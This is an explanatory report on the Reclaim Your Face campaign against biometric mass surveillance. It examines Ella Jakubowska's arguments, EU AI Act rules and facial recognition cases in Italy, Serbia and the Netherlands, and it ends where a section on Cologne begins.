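# The national surveillance cases cited by Ella Jakubowska and the Reclaim Your Face campaign

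## The campaign, its demand and the evidence Jakubowska used

Reclaim Your Face was a European campaign for a legal ban on biometric mass surveillance. It used that term for the indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted processing of data about people's faces, bodies or behaviour in public spaces. Seven civil society groups launched the campaign in November 2020. Reclaim Your Face listed them at the time as SHARE Foundation (Serbia), Bits of Freedom (Netherlands), Hermes Center (Italy), Iuridicum Remedium (Czechia), Homo Digitalis (Greece), Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi). EDRi, a Brussels-based network that then had 44 member organisations, led the coalition. Ella Jakubowska, who worked on EDRi's policy staff, became one of the campaign's main public voices.

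The campaign used national cases as evidence, including the SARI facial recognition system bought by the Italian police, the Huawei cameras in Belgrade, police deployments in the Netherlands and Germany, and later the French video surveillance law for the Paris 2024 Olympics. These cases involve different technologies under different laws, and Jakubowska did not speak about all of them herself.

### The demand and the citizens' initiative

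The legal argument predates the campaign by six months. *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* (Jakubowska and Naranjo, 2020) based it on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which lets a government limit a right only if the limit is set out in law, is necessary and proportionate, and preserves the essence of the right. The paper argued that cameras that process every face in a square include people who are not suspected of anything and have no real way to refuse. It concluded that such use fails the Charter's test whatever its purpose, and was therefore already unlawful. It also considered the practice unlawful under the EU's two main data protection laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers police work.

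The authors argued that a new ban was needed on something already illegal because existing law was poorly enforced. National data protection authorities, the independent regulators of personal data, lacked money and political backing. Many deployments had gone ahead with no clear legal basis (a specific law allowing an authority to process biometric data) and no sign of a data protection impact assessment, the written analysis of risks to people's rights that must come before high-risk processing. This argument is reasonable, but the breadth of the proposed ban is harder to defend. It would cover any biometric processing in public space with even the potential to establish mass surveillance. The authors also deliberately treated identifying a person and merely detecting how someone looks or behaves as the same problem, although EU legislators later treated them differently.

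The campaign turned this argument into a European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's official petition procedure. If one million EU nationals sign, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries, the European Commission must meet the organisers and publish a formal response, but it does not have to propose a law. In the official text, given in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, the organisers asked the Commission to prohibit indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted uses of biometrics that can lead to unlawful mass surveillance. The ban would cover public bodies and private companies, even for trials. The organisers wrote that existing law was not enough because its general principles come with broad exceptions and the Law Enforcement Directive leaves each state room to permit such uses in national law.

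The European Commission (2021) registered the initiative on 7 January 2021, and signature collection opened on 17 February. The organisers originally had twelve months, but the Commission extended the period to 1 August 2022 because of the pandemic. The official representatives were Diego Naranjo, Jakubowska's co-author, and Riccardo Coluccini, an Italian campaigner. Declared funding came to about €46,800, all but €2,000 of it from EDRi.

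The initiative fell far short of its target, so the Commission owed the organisers no formal reply. It had 56,000 signatures by 7 July 2021, according to EDRi's *Booklet*, a web announcement of that date, and almost 65,000 by the end of the year, according to Reclaim Your Face's *How can you influence the AI Act*. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) gives a final figure of "almost 80 thousand", about 8 per cent of the target. This is the campaign's own rounded number, not a total certified by national authorities. Almost 30,000 of the signatures came from Germany.

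The campaigners attributed the result partly to their refusal, on principle, to buy targeted advertising on social media, which all six initiatives that had ever reached a million signatures had used. They also claimed a larger success in influencing the Commission, which in April 2021, two months after signing began, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act that banned some forms of biometric surveillance. The timing suggests influence but is weak evidence of it, because the campaign had itself noted in its launch statement of November 2020 that the Commission was already considering a ban.

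### Jakubowska's position and argument

Jakubowska was EDRi's policy and campaigns officer when the initiative opened and later its senior policy advisor, leading its advocacy on facial recognition. EDRi (2024) announced her appointment as head of policy on 27 February 2024. *Ella Jakubowska*, an undated contributor profile from Tech Policy Press, lists the same post, and no later move was found.

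Jakubowska set out her general case most clearly in SHARE Foundation's *SHARE Interview*, a conversation from June 2020. She argued that people lose their anonymity once cameras can recognise a face and officials can link it to other databases, because their movements, contacts and records are then tied to something they cannot leave at home. She also described a chilling effect, in which people who know they are on camera behave differently, speak less freely and may stop meeting certain others because of how it looks, even if they have done nothing wrong. She warned of function creep, the reuse of a system for purposes its buyers did not announce. A government that has already paid for the cameras has an economic reason to do more with them, and nobody will have written safeguards for the new use. She said that even unlocking a phone with one's face helps normalise the technology, because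 it teaches people to treat their face as a kind of password. She saw behind all of this the growing influence of private companies over governments, and a path towards authoritarian social control.

The evidence behind these claims is uneven. Jakubowska called the behavioural changes well substantiated but cited no study in the interview. The 2020 paper relies heavily on a 1983 judgment of Germany's Constitutional Court, which contains reasoning about how a person who feels watched would act but no measurements of behaviour. The paper gives a more concrete example of function creep, in which EU states collected communications metadata in bulk to find terrorists and then widened its use to crimes such as burglary.

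Jakubowska and Naranjo object to error rates, especially the higher rates for women of colour. They add that a system with no errors could be worse because it would track people more effectively, so a government cannot answer this second objection by buying better software.

### How a face becomes a match

Facial recognition software first finds a face in an image, then rotates and scales it to a standard position. To do so, it looks for points such as the eyes, nose and chin, as Digital Freedom Fund's *Law Enforcement and Facial Recognition Technologies in Italy* explains for SARI. In most current systems, a neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The network has been trained to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people.

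The software compares two templates, *a* and *b*, by calculating a similarity score. A common score is the cosine of the angle between them, (*a*·*b*)/(‖*a*‖‖*b*‖), which approaches 1 as the angle shrinks. The software reports a possible match when the score exceeds a threshold that the operator sets. Raising the threshold makes the software flag fewer innocent people but miss more wanted ones.

Even a low error rate can produce many false alerts. A hypothetical system might wrongly match two strangers once in a million comparisons. If its watch-list (the set of wanted faces) contains 10,000 people, the system compares each passer-by with 10,000 faces, so the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1 per cent. In a station with 50,000 passengers a day, that means roughly 500 false alerts, however few wanted people pass through. Real rates depend on the software,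 the light, the camera angle and whose faces are in view.

Police can use this technology in two ways. One is live facial recognition, in which software compares passers-by with a watch-list as cameras film them. *Riconoscimento facciale* (2021), from the Italian data protection authority (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali), describes the live version of SARI as software that analyses, in real time, the faces of people filmed by cameras across a chosen area. The campaign's objection applies most strongly to live use, because the system has to make a template of every face, if only for a moment, to check whether the person is on the watch-list.

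Retrospective facial recognition searches a database for a person in a recorded image, which may be hours or years old. It typically returns a ranked list of candidates, from which an investigator has to choose. The Commission argued that the extra time allows for safeguards. Jakubowska, Maryam and Mahmoudi replied in *Retrospective facial recognition surveillance conceals human rights abuses in plain sight* that delay does not restore anonymity and lets police go back through old footage, such as that of a protest. A search for one burglar need not involve facial templates of everyone in the street, but the database may hold millions of people, and the footage stays searchable for as long as someone keeps it.

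Algorithmic video surveillance, which does neither of these things, looks for predefined events in camera footage without naming anyone. The French version flags events such as unattended luggage and dangerous crowd movements, according to Biometric Update's *French top court OKs AI surveillance at Olympics but no biometrics*. The main dispute in the French case is whether analysing how bodies move still counts as biometric processing.

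### Who cited which case

The 2020 paper counted at least 15 European countries that had experimented with biometric technologies in public spaces, among them Italy, Serbia, the Netherlands, Germany and France. Belgrade appears in a footnote citing SHARE Foundation's work. The paper examined a facial recognition entry system planned for a high school in Marseille more closely than any other deployment. Filip Milošević, who interviewed Jakubowska for SHARE, brought up the cameras going up around Belgrade. She answered in general terms about public space and power, and did not discuss the Serbian system.

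The text that opened Reclaim Your Face's initiative in February 2021 is divided in the same way. Jakubowska's quotation places the petition in a European tradition of protest, alongside the fight for universal suffrage and Poland's Solidarność movement. The list of cases, which includes the Belgrade streets and a camera system in the Italian city of Como, is in the coalition's unsigned text. A longer list in EDRi's *Evidence shows a European future that is dystopian* is also unsigned coalition text, and adds the police trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station and the surveillance of G20 protesters in Hamburg.

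In July 2021 EDRi published a report on Germany, the Netherlands and Poland. The Edinburgh International Justice Initiative wrote it, so the findings are not Jakubowska's own. In EDRi's announcement of the report, she said that biometric mass surveillance turns the presumption of innocence on its head.

Jakubowska's most specific published account of individual cases is the April 2023 Euronews article on retrospective recognition, which she wrote with Hajira Maryam and Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International. It opens with "Mr H", whom a French court convicted of theft after a facial recognition search, and mentions a Dutch football supporter who was fined over a match he had not attended.

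No statement in Jakubowska's own name on SARI or the Olympics law has been found. The Euronews article says that European countries have begun to legalise biometric mass surveillance, which may well refer to France, but it names no law. Hermes Center made the case against SARI on the campaign's website and as guest author of EDRi's *Initial wins in Italy* (2021). La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, wrote the attack on the Olympics law that the campaign republished as *France becomes the first European country to legalise biometric surveillance*. EDRi itself is on record against that law, since it lists an open letter of 8 March 2023 opposing it among its position papers.

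### What the AI Act allows

The European Parliament entered negotiations on the AI Act seeking a total ban on biometric identification in public spaces, while several governments wanted more leeway for their police. Magenta (2026), in *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*, summarises the outcome as a ban with exceptions. The Act uses the term "remote biometric identification" for identifying people at a distance without their active involvement, and it treats live ("real-time") and retrospective ("post") use separately.

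Since 2 February 2025 the Act has prohibited live identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, except for three purposes:

- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction or trafficking;
- preventing an imminent terrorist threat or a comparable threat to life;
- finding suspects in serious offences on a closed list of 16.

Even then, police need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an urgent case they may start without it, but must apply for it within 24 hours.

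The exceptions also apply only in member states that have passed a national law permitting live use. Article 5 lets each state decide whether to pass one and requires the law to set detailed rules, which may be stricter than the Act. Without such a law, a state's police may not use live identification even to look for a kidnapped child. Italy's government had a draft decree of this kind before parliamentary committees in July 2026.

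Retrospective identification is lawful under the Act but falls into its "high-risk" class. Article 26 requires police who search for a particular suspect to obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They are exempt if they are making a first identification of a possible suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence. That exemption is wide, because many searches are made to identify a suspect for the first time. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person, as well as decisions that harm someone based only on a match. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so the date in the amended text may be later.

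The Act does not cover national security. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, traced this exemption through more than 100 documents from closed meetings of EU ambassadors. France insisted on it in November 2022, and eight other governments later backed France. The journalists concluded that police could now freely use AI surveillance on a protest by invoking national security. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, disagreed. He told them that an exception in the Act is not a permission and that national constitutions still apply. Ekker is right about the law, but a constitutional challenge usually comes after the surveillance has taken place.

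The ban on live identification does not cover software that only detects events, because such software does not identify anyone. Serbia is not an EU member, so Serbians without an EU nationality could not sign the initiative, even though the Serbian SHARE Foundation helped to found the campaign. A law resulting from the initiative would not have applied in Serbia, and the AI Act does not bind the Serbian police.

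## Italy and Serbia: facial recognition bought before there was a law for it

The interior ministries of Italy and Serbia both bought facial recognition before their countries had a law on how police could use it. Italy's regulator blocked the live system in 2021, and the government brought in a law in September 2026. Serbia's government published draft laws in 2021 and 2022 but withdrew both.

### The two parts of SARI

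Italy's Interior Ministry bought SARI, an automatic image recognition system, in 2017. The name covers two products that raise different legal questions.

SARI Enterprise does retrospective facial recognition on AFIS, the police database of fingerprints and identification photographs. By the ministry's count, AFIS held about 17.6 million records on 9.9 million people in 2019, of whom about 2.1 million were Italian citizens. The Garante approved SARI Enterprise in July 2018, reasoning that officers already searched these photographs by typing in a description, so the software only automated one step of an existing procedure. This reasoning does not account for how many more searches the police can run with software that compares faces. Foreigners also face most of the risk of a wrong match, because they make up most of the database.

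SARI Real Time is the live system. It is portable, so the police can use it where they choose, and its watch-list holds up to 10,000 faces. It can also record footage, so it doubles as ordinary video surveillance. According to Statewatch's *Italy*, the EU's Internal Security Fund paid part of the cost.

The ministry kept preparing to deploy the live system while its correspondence with the regulator, the Garante, was stalled. Riccardo Coluccini reported this in January 2021. According to Statewatch, he found through freedom of information requests that the correspondence had stopped when the Garante asked for a data protection impact assessment. Coluccini also represented the citizens' initiative, so the campaign was relying partly on evidence found by one of its own people. The Garante's later opinion supports the main point, that the ministry had bought a system it had no legal power to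 use.

### The Garante's opinion of March 2021

The Garante adopted its opinion on SARI Real Time on 25 March 2021 and published it on 16 April. By then the ministry had submitted an impact assessment but had not yet switched the system on.

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali made two objections in its opinion. The first was that the ministry had no legal basis, because Italian data protection law allows police to process biometric data only under a specific provision, and the Garante found none in the ministry's papers. The second was that the system would also create templates of people at a political demonstration in whom the police had no interest. The ministry answered that it would delete the images immediately, but the Garante rejected this because the processing would already have happened. It described the result as a move from the targeted surveillance of some individuals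 to the possibility of "universal surveillance".

This was close to the campaign's argument, and it came from a regulator with the power to stop the system. It is not evidence that Italian police had already scanned crowds with SARI Real Time.

A government can meet the first objection by passing a law. The Garante said such a law should define when police may use the system and leave them little discretion. It should also cover who can go on a watch-list, what happens after a false match, and whether the software works properly on people from ethnic minorities. The second objection remains under any law because a live system scans everyone present, although a narrow law can make the scanning rare.

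### Como and the moratorium

The Garante had already applied the same reasoning to a city. In 2019 Como installed Huawei cameras with facial recognition in a park near its main railway station, where migrants had camped in 2016 after Switzerland turned them back at the border. In February 2020 the Garante ordered the city to stop because the council had relied on general urban security rules, none of which authorised biometric processing. Como is a small case, but in one respect it is better evidence for the campaign than SARI Real Time, because the city had installed the equipment in a public place.

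In December 2021, Italy's parliament suspended the installation and use of video surveillance with facial recognition in public places, by both public bodies and private companies, until a new law arrived or, at the latest, the end of 2023. A later decree extended the moratorium's final date to the end of 2025.

The moratorium was weakest on law enforcement, the campaign's greatest concern. Police could still use the technology to prevent and prosecute crime if the Garante gave a favourable opinion, and courts and prosecutors did not need one. This made the regulator the main check on the police, and it held for several years. Il Post's *Come funzionerebbe il riconoscimento facciale che vuole il governo* (2026) reports that the Garante had blocked every attempt to install facial recognition in Italian cities up to July 2026.

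### The decree of 2026

In September 2025 Italy's parliament passed a general law on artificial intelligence that required the government to write rules for police use. The cabinet approved a first draft on 10 June 2026 and sent it to parliament for an opinion. The explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) sets out three uses of facial recognition, each with its own procedure.

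| Use in the June draft | Purpose | Who authorises it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, preventive (Article 8) | Terrorist attacks and other serious threats to life or safety; missing people; victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation | Public prosecutor | 15 days, renewable; a stated area and stated people |
| Live, in a criminal investigation (Article 13) | Suspects and fugitives | Judge, at the prosecutor's request | 15 days, renewable; for suspects, offences on the AI Act's list with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
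| Retrospective, on existing cameras (Article 10) | People already under suspicion after a crime | Nobody outside the police | Storage for seven days |

In an emergency, the police could start a preventive live search after notifying the prosecutor orally. They then had 24 hours to request authorisation, and the prosecutor had another 24 hours to decide. If the prosecutor refused, the police had to stop the search and delete the data.

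The rules on live facial recognition followed the AI Act's exceptions closely. The bigger dispute was over Article 10, which would have let police store the biometric data of everyone entering a place or event with "public order and security needs". In a stadium with numbered seats, they could also have stored each person's name and seat. After a crime, the software would have compared the suspect with everyone whose data was stored. Venue managers and event organisers could have bought the equipment and lent it to the police free of charge, so the cost to police would not have limited how far the system spread. The government argued that collecting faces and recognising them are separate stages, so the system would not count as live identification.

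Mitja Gialuz, a professor of criminal procedure in Genoa, criticised the draft before the Chamber of Deputies' justice committee on 23 July. Gialuz (2026) welcomed it as a step forward in giving systems such as SARI a legal basis, but called Article 10 the most problematic provision. It would create an archive of faces, times and places from people not suspected of any crime, on very generic grounds. Police could then search the archive when investigating any offence.

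Gialuz also found that Article 10 did not fit the AI Act's exemption that lets police make a first identification without authorisation. A typical case is an unidentified robber caught on camera. The Italian draft covered people who were already suspects, so in his reading the exemption did not apply and the police needed a judge's authorisation. This objection is strong because it rests on the wording of the two texts rather than on a prediction about how police would behave.

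He criticised the rules on live recognition more cautiously. He said EU case law does not strictly require a judge's approval for preventive searches, but that prosecutors are poorly placed to refuse requests from police chiefs because they depend on those same chiefs for staff to run investigations. He also pointed out that the draft let police officers activate live recognition themselves in urgent investigations, which they are never allowed to do with a wiretap.

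A civil society coalition that includes Hermes Center asked parliament to delete Article 10. Its submission, *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), also challenged the oral emergency procedure and asked parliament to remove drug trafficking from the list of offences that justify live searches.

At the end of July, a European Commission spokesperson said the EU did not want AI used to monitor where people go each day in public spaces and called this "a clear ban", according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). Government sources replied that Italy would respect the AI Act, and a committee of the Chamber postponed its vote. The spokesperson's phrase describes the general rule but leaves out the exceptions, which Italy was entitled to use, though it was more convincing as a criticism of Article 10.

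The cabinet gave its final approval on 4 August, with changes that Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) links to the EU's warning. Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, also describes a week of quarrels between two governing parties, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia. The most important change bars police from biometrically processing footage of squares, stadiums and marches in advance. They may still keep the footage for seven days, but they can run facial recognition on it only after a crime.

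That is a real concession, because no standing archive of templates exists before an incident. But it is limited, since the footage stays searchable for a week and searching it for a suspect presumably still means making templates of the other people in it. Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a legal summary of the final decree, says police may still link face images to the identity details on people's tickets.

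The second advertised change was a double check by prosecutor and judge. The il Giornale article *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) listed it first among the new safeguards. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said the scrutiny was split between prosecutor and judge in different ways, depending partly on urgency. The June draft already split the work between them, with prosecutors handling prevention and judges handling investigations, so it is doubtful that every search now needs approval from both.

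The rules became Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026. The official gazette published it on 15 September, and it took effect on 30 September (NT+ Diritto, *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, 2026). It defines the permitted situations well, judged against the Garante's 2021 list. The June draft required watch-lists to be suited to the particular search and drawn from police archives or lawfully obtained images, and it banned databases scraped from the web. To guard against false matches, it required a qualified person to review results before they affected anyone, though Gialuz wanted two independent people to confirm each retrospective match. The draft left accuracy and bias, which the Garante had raised as a concern for ethnic minorities, to a later ministerial decree.

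### Has Italy switched it on?

Italian police gained the power to use live facial recognition on 30 September, when the decree took effect, but no public record has been found of a system, a city or a first operation. No announcement has been found that the ministry has revived SARI Real Time, which is now almost a decade old. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026), published by Biometric Update on 1 October, referred to "Italy's deployment", a broader claim than the legal accounts support.

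The June draft also requires two steps before police can use a live system: the police must assess its effect on fundamental rights, and the Interior Ministry must set minimum technical standards after consulting the Garante. The police must notify the Garante after each use, but a court can delay the notice for three months and then for three more, so the regulator could learn of the first deployment well after it takes place. The Garante has recently asked for adequate safeguards and warned against mass surveillance, according to an undated ANSA headline, *Garante Privacy, 'sull'IA e riconoscimento facciale servono garanzie adeguate'*.

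### Belgrade's thousand cameras

Serbia's project was larger from the start and much more secretive. In early 2019 the interior minister, Nebojša Stefanović, and the police director, Vladimir Rebić, announced 1,000 cameras at 800 locations in Belgrade. They said the cameras, made by the Chinese company Huawei, would recognise faces and number plates. The minister promised that the cameras would cover every significant street and passageway. Later plans raised the total to about 8,000.

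SHARE Foundation asked the ministry for the procurement documents, the list of locations and the crime analysis used to choose them. The ministry replied that the procurement was confidential and that it had no document containing the list or the analysis. The second claim is hard to reconcile with an announcement that had just given an exact number of locations.

Huawei had disclosed more in a case study on its website, which described a test with nine cameras, a partnership agreement with the ministry in 2017 and a first phase of 100 cameras at more than 60 sites. According to the case study, the ministry became interested after a fatal hit-and-run in Belgrade, when the driver fled to China and police there used a photograph to help find him within days. The page disappeared soon after SHARE wrote about it in March 2019, but SHARE had kept a copy. Because the case study was marketing, it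 is weak evidence of how well the system worked, but it is better evidence of what Huawei had delivered. It showed that installation had begun well before the minister's announcement.

Serbia's new data protection law, modelled on the EU's, began to apply in August 2019, and the ministry produced an impact assessment the following month. SHARE and two other Serbian organisations argued that the assessment met neither the formal nor the substantive requirements, and in November the Commissioner, Serbia's data protection authority, also found it inadequate. Unlike the Garante's opinion on SARI, the Commissioner's finding came after cameras had started to appear on the streets. The ministry treated the finding as a problem with its paperwork, and installation continued.

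Since the ministry would not publish a full map, volunteers made one. Their initiative, Hiljade kamera ("Thousands of Cameras"), began in 2020 and asked people in Belgrade to photograph cameras and report their locations. The map documents locations and types of equipment well, but it cannot show what software is used with the cameras, which became the main point in dispute.

### Withdrawn laws and fined protesters

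The Serbian government told its critics that the recognition software was not in use and that the cameras worked as ordinary video surveillance. It nevertheless tried to legalise the software. A draft law on internal affairs published in 2021 would have given the police a legal basis for biometric surveillance of public space. The interior minister at the time, Aleksandar Vulin, withdrew it that September after objections in Serbia and abroad. A new version appeared in December 2022, and the government withdrew it before the end of the month.

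These withdrawals are the campaign's clearest success in Serbia, but they left the cameras in place. The ministry had asked for a legal basis twice, which weakens any claim that the police already had the power they needed.

The best-known evidence of actual use comes from the environmental protests of late 2021, when crowds blocked roads across Serbia. Some participants later received fines by post, although they said no officer had stopped them or asked for their papers. Activists suspected that police had used facial recognition, which could have identified the protesters from recorded footage. A simpler explanation is that local police may have recognised regular protesters by sight or seen pictures that people posted of themselves at the demonstrations. Without the case files or the system's logs, the fines justify an investigation but prove little about whether police used the software.

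Reports in 2026 by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) shifted attention from the cameras to two software products: NeoFace Watch, from the Japanese company NEC, and FindFace, from the Russian company NtechLab, whose technology Moscow's camera network has used. Both can compare faces in video with a watch-list. If Serbian authorities have working copies, the old assurance that the cameras only record depends entirely on how officials choose to use the software. Having the software would not show that anyone had connected it to the Belgrade cameras.

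Serbia was drafting new police and AI laws in 2026, but it is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights whatever those laws contain. In July 2023, in *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition on a man exercising his freedom of expression. Gialuz cited the judgment to the Italian parliament because the court also requires a good-quality legal basis and a high level of justification, above all for live recognition. A Serbian protester could also rely on the judgment, but would first need some proof that the police had used the software.

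## Dutch and German police: databases, city cameras and trials

Police in the Netherlands and Germany acknowledge using facial recognition to search photograph databases. The dispute is about who is in the databases and whether the authorities have also scanned people in the street. Much of the campaign's evidence comes from *A Legal Analysis of Biometric Mass Surveillance Practices* (Montag, Mcleod and colleagues, 2021), which EDRi commissioned and promoted as *The Rise and Rise of Biometric Mass Surveillance in the EU*.

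### Who wrote the study, and how

The six researchers were University of Edinburgh students working for a student-run group that offers free legal research. They state that they are not lawyers. Each pair covered one country and included at least one native speaker. They collected examples from laws, court decisions, government papers, news reports and freedom of information requests, then compared them with national, European and international law. EDRi, where Jakubowska was their contact, wrote the foreword and the introductions to the country chapters.

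The students did not inspect any systems. Much of the Dutch chapter relies on newspaper investigations and work by Bits of Freedom, a founding member of the campaign. The students also define biometric processing very broadly, including the collection and storage of biometric data that nobody has yet analysed. This definition matters most in Cologne, where the cameras' capabilities are much better documented than their use.

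### CATCH and the one-in-twelve claim

Dutch police have used a search system called CATCH since 2016. Like SARI Enterprise in Italy, it does retrospective facial recognition, using pictures from security cameras, bodycams and members of the public. Its criminal database covers people suspected or convicted of crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years, as well as people who refused to identify themselves when arrested. Montag and colleagues put its size at 2.3 million pictures of 1.4 million people. Police may keep the data for 20 to 80 years.

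Two police experts assess the possible matches independently. If they disagree, the more cautious conclusion stands. The strongest conclusion they can reach is that there are "a lot of similarities". No outside body approves the search beforehand.

Police found 93 matches from 977 searches in 2017 and 82 from 961 pictures in 2018. In 2019, about 8 per cent of 1,027 pictures produced a match. The students argued that such a low success rate makes it doubtful that CATCH meets the legal test, which allows police to process biometric data only when this is unavoidable. That argument is weak, since a search can fail simply because the person has never been arrested, and a system that identifies 80 or 90 unknown suspects a year may still be valuable if the cases are serious. There is no figure for how many of those matches helped to solve a crime.

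The police justify CATCH by arguing that many investigations cannot start until officers know who is in a picture. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives this as the system's purpose in its entry *CATCH (Central Automatic TeChnology for Recognition of Persons)*. According to the police's annual report, *Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning (CATCH) Jaarcijfers 2023*, officers may compare faces only if knowing the person's identity would contribute substantially to preventing, investigating or prosecuting an offence.

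In 2019, a court in Zeeland-West-Brabant acquitted a man accused of theft and money laundering because the prosecution had little evidence against him beyond a facial recognition match. EDRi presented the acquittal as evidence of the technology's inherent limitations, but it is at least as good an example of a court treating a match as a lead rather than as proof.

The campaign's best-known Dutch figure comes from Lotte Houwing of Bits of Freedom, who said in EDRi's *Biometric mass surveillance flourishes in Germany and the Netherlands* (2021) that the faces of "1 in 12 citizens" were in the police database, "often without any justification". The ratio is about right, since 1.4 million people is one in 12.5 of the roughly 17.5 million who lived in the Netherlands. But "citizens" is wrong, because the database also contains foreign nationals, some of whom may never have lived in the country.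 Utrecht University's *Expats, asylum seekers and foreign students in biometric police database* gives a later count of 1.2 million people, which makes the ratio closer to one in 15.

The second half of her claim is well supported. In March 2021 the news site Nu.nl found that almost 180,000 people might be eligible for removal, about one in eight of those on file. Police and the justice minister accepted that tens of thousands of people were probably in the database without justification. The police had carried out only 14,914 removals, about 8.3 per cent of the 180,000, which the students misstate as 0.83 per cent. Dutch News' *Police remove 218,000 photos from facial recognition database* (2021) later reported a larger clean-up during 2020, which still left more than 2.65 million photographs. The police recognised 116 people that year.

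Nu.nl also found that the police had introduced CATCH without formally assessing its privacy risks. The law did not require such an assessment at the time. The Algorithm Register now lists a data protection impact assessment for CATCH and classifies it as a high-risk AI system.

### Seven million foreigners

Police can use the same software to search a separate database of photographs of foreign nationals. Most people in it have never been suspects, which makes it the more troubling of the two. Dutch News' *Expats, foreign students* (2023) reported that it held about eight million photographs of at least 6.5 million people, including students and workers who had supplied a passport photograph for a residence permit. Legal experts told the broadcaster RTL Nieuws that the police were breaking the law by keeping pictures of innocent people.

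The police need more permission to search this database than the criminal one. A prosecutor must order the search and an examining judge must approve it. The offence must be serious enough for pre-trial detention, and either there must be reason to think the suspect is foreign or the investigation must have reached a dead end. These safeguards limit searches but do not remove the unequal treatment. A foreign student who has never been arrested can come up as a possible match in a robbery investigation, while a Dutch citizen with an equally clean record is in neither database.

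Dutch institutions have disagreed about whether the state should collect the photographs. In April 2020 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled that taking foreigners' fingerprints and facial images was necessary to prevent identity fraud. Later that year the data protection authority said the government had not shown that collecting them was necessary or proportionate. The ruling supports collection for immigration purposes more clearly than it supports criminal searches. The searches were still part of Dutch practice at the end of 2025. A document of 17 December from the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025) explains how police can use CATCH to look for an unknown suspect among foreign nationals.

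There is much less evidence on Clearview AI, an American company that built a face search engine from billions of online pictures. BuzzFeed News listed the Dutch government among Clearview's customers in 2020 but did not establish which agency was involved. The government denied that the police used Clearview.

Protests have since become a more pressing concern. Dutch News reported in *Amnesty wants ban on facial recognition to identify protesters* (2024) that at least seven people received letters warning of prosecution after one demonstration, although they could prove they had been elsewhere. One of them, Kirsten Verdel, had been at a wedding and never learned how the police had identified her. The police said they used facial recognition, but not in real time. As with the fined protesters in Serbia, the letters do not prove that software made the mistake, and the people accused may have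 no way of finding out whether it did.

### Doorbells and Living Labs

Reclaim Your Face's *Biometric mass surveillance in Germany, the Netherlands, Poland* reported an allegation that Dutch police had paid people to share private camera footage for facial recognition. The country chapter instead describes a police register called Camera in Beeld ("Camera in View"), where owners can list their security cameras so that officers know whom to ask for footage after a crime. By December 2019 the register had about 228,500 cameras, almost 88 per cent of which filmed at least some public space.

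Public money helped the register grow. The justice ministry subsidised free video doorbells in at least four municipalities, which distributed around 360 and registered them automatically. Gouda offered residents €250 if they bought a doorbell and registered it. The police offered a free check of a camera's quality, which also put the camera on the register. The chapter records no payment by the police for footage.

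The campaign's underlying concern is still reasonable. Police normally need a mayor's permission to install cameras in public space, but private cameras can give them similar coverage without it, and police can run CATCH on the recordings. The benefits look small. In Almere's trial, the police requested doorbell footage 12 times. Ten recordings showed no recognisable face, and the other two led to further inquiries but no convictions. Burglaries fell at the same rate as in a neighbourhood without the doorbells.

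The campaign also accused Dutch cities of turning residents into test subjects in "Living Labs", areas where police, councils and companies try out surveillance technology. Roermond's project, which began in January 2019, aimed to catch travelling shoplifters at a shopping centre. Cameras read number plates, and software combined the make of the car, its route and other details into a risk score. Officers could then stop a high-scoring car under ordinary traffic law.

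The project was biometric only in a loose sense and did not use facial recognition. The stronger objection is discrimination, because the police defined the target group in a way that excluded Dutch nationals and focused on people from Eastern Europe. They had not carried out a data protection impact assessment and told Amnesty International that they could not show whether the project worked.

The Eindhoven project came closer to the campaign's definition. Cameras on Stratumseind, a street of bars, tracked people as moving dots, and software looked for patterns that might indicate a fight or a thief walking slowly up and down. This is algorithmic video surveillance, the technology later at issue in France. The project also tested whether coloured light or the smell of oranges would calm people down.

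### A carnival and a football fan

EDRi's press statement does not mention the clearest Dutch example of live facial recognition in a public street, which took place at the 2019 carnival in Den Bosch. Organisers scanned everyone entering one street, including people in costume, and compared their faces with those of people who had misbehaved at an earlier carnival or had a ban. According to Montag and colleagues, the system processed 11,381 faces and found fewer than ten banned people. Its users called it a luxury, which makes it hard to argue that scanning everyone else was necessary.

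The case of the wrongly fined football supporter in the article by Jakubowska and colleagues matches one from the same city. FC Den Bosch used 24 cameras at its turnstiles to compare supporters with people filmed during incidents. The club banned a 20-year-old for violence he had not committed, and he did not contest the ban because he had no plans to return. He then received a €1,000 fine for supposedly entering the stadium during the ban. After he contacted the club, it withdrew its accusation and explained that his face and posture were similar to those of the man on film.

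The club ran this system, so the case provides little evidence about police practice. It is good evidence of a more general problem, which is that a person checking a computer's suggestion may be inclined to agree with it. It also shows why the campaign wanted its ban to cover private companies.

### What the cameras in Cologne did

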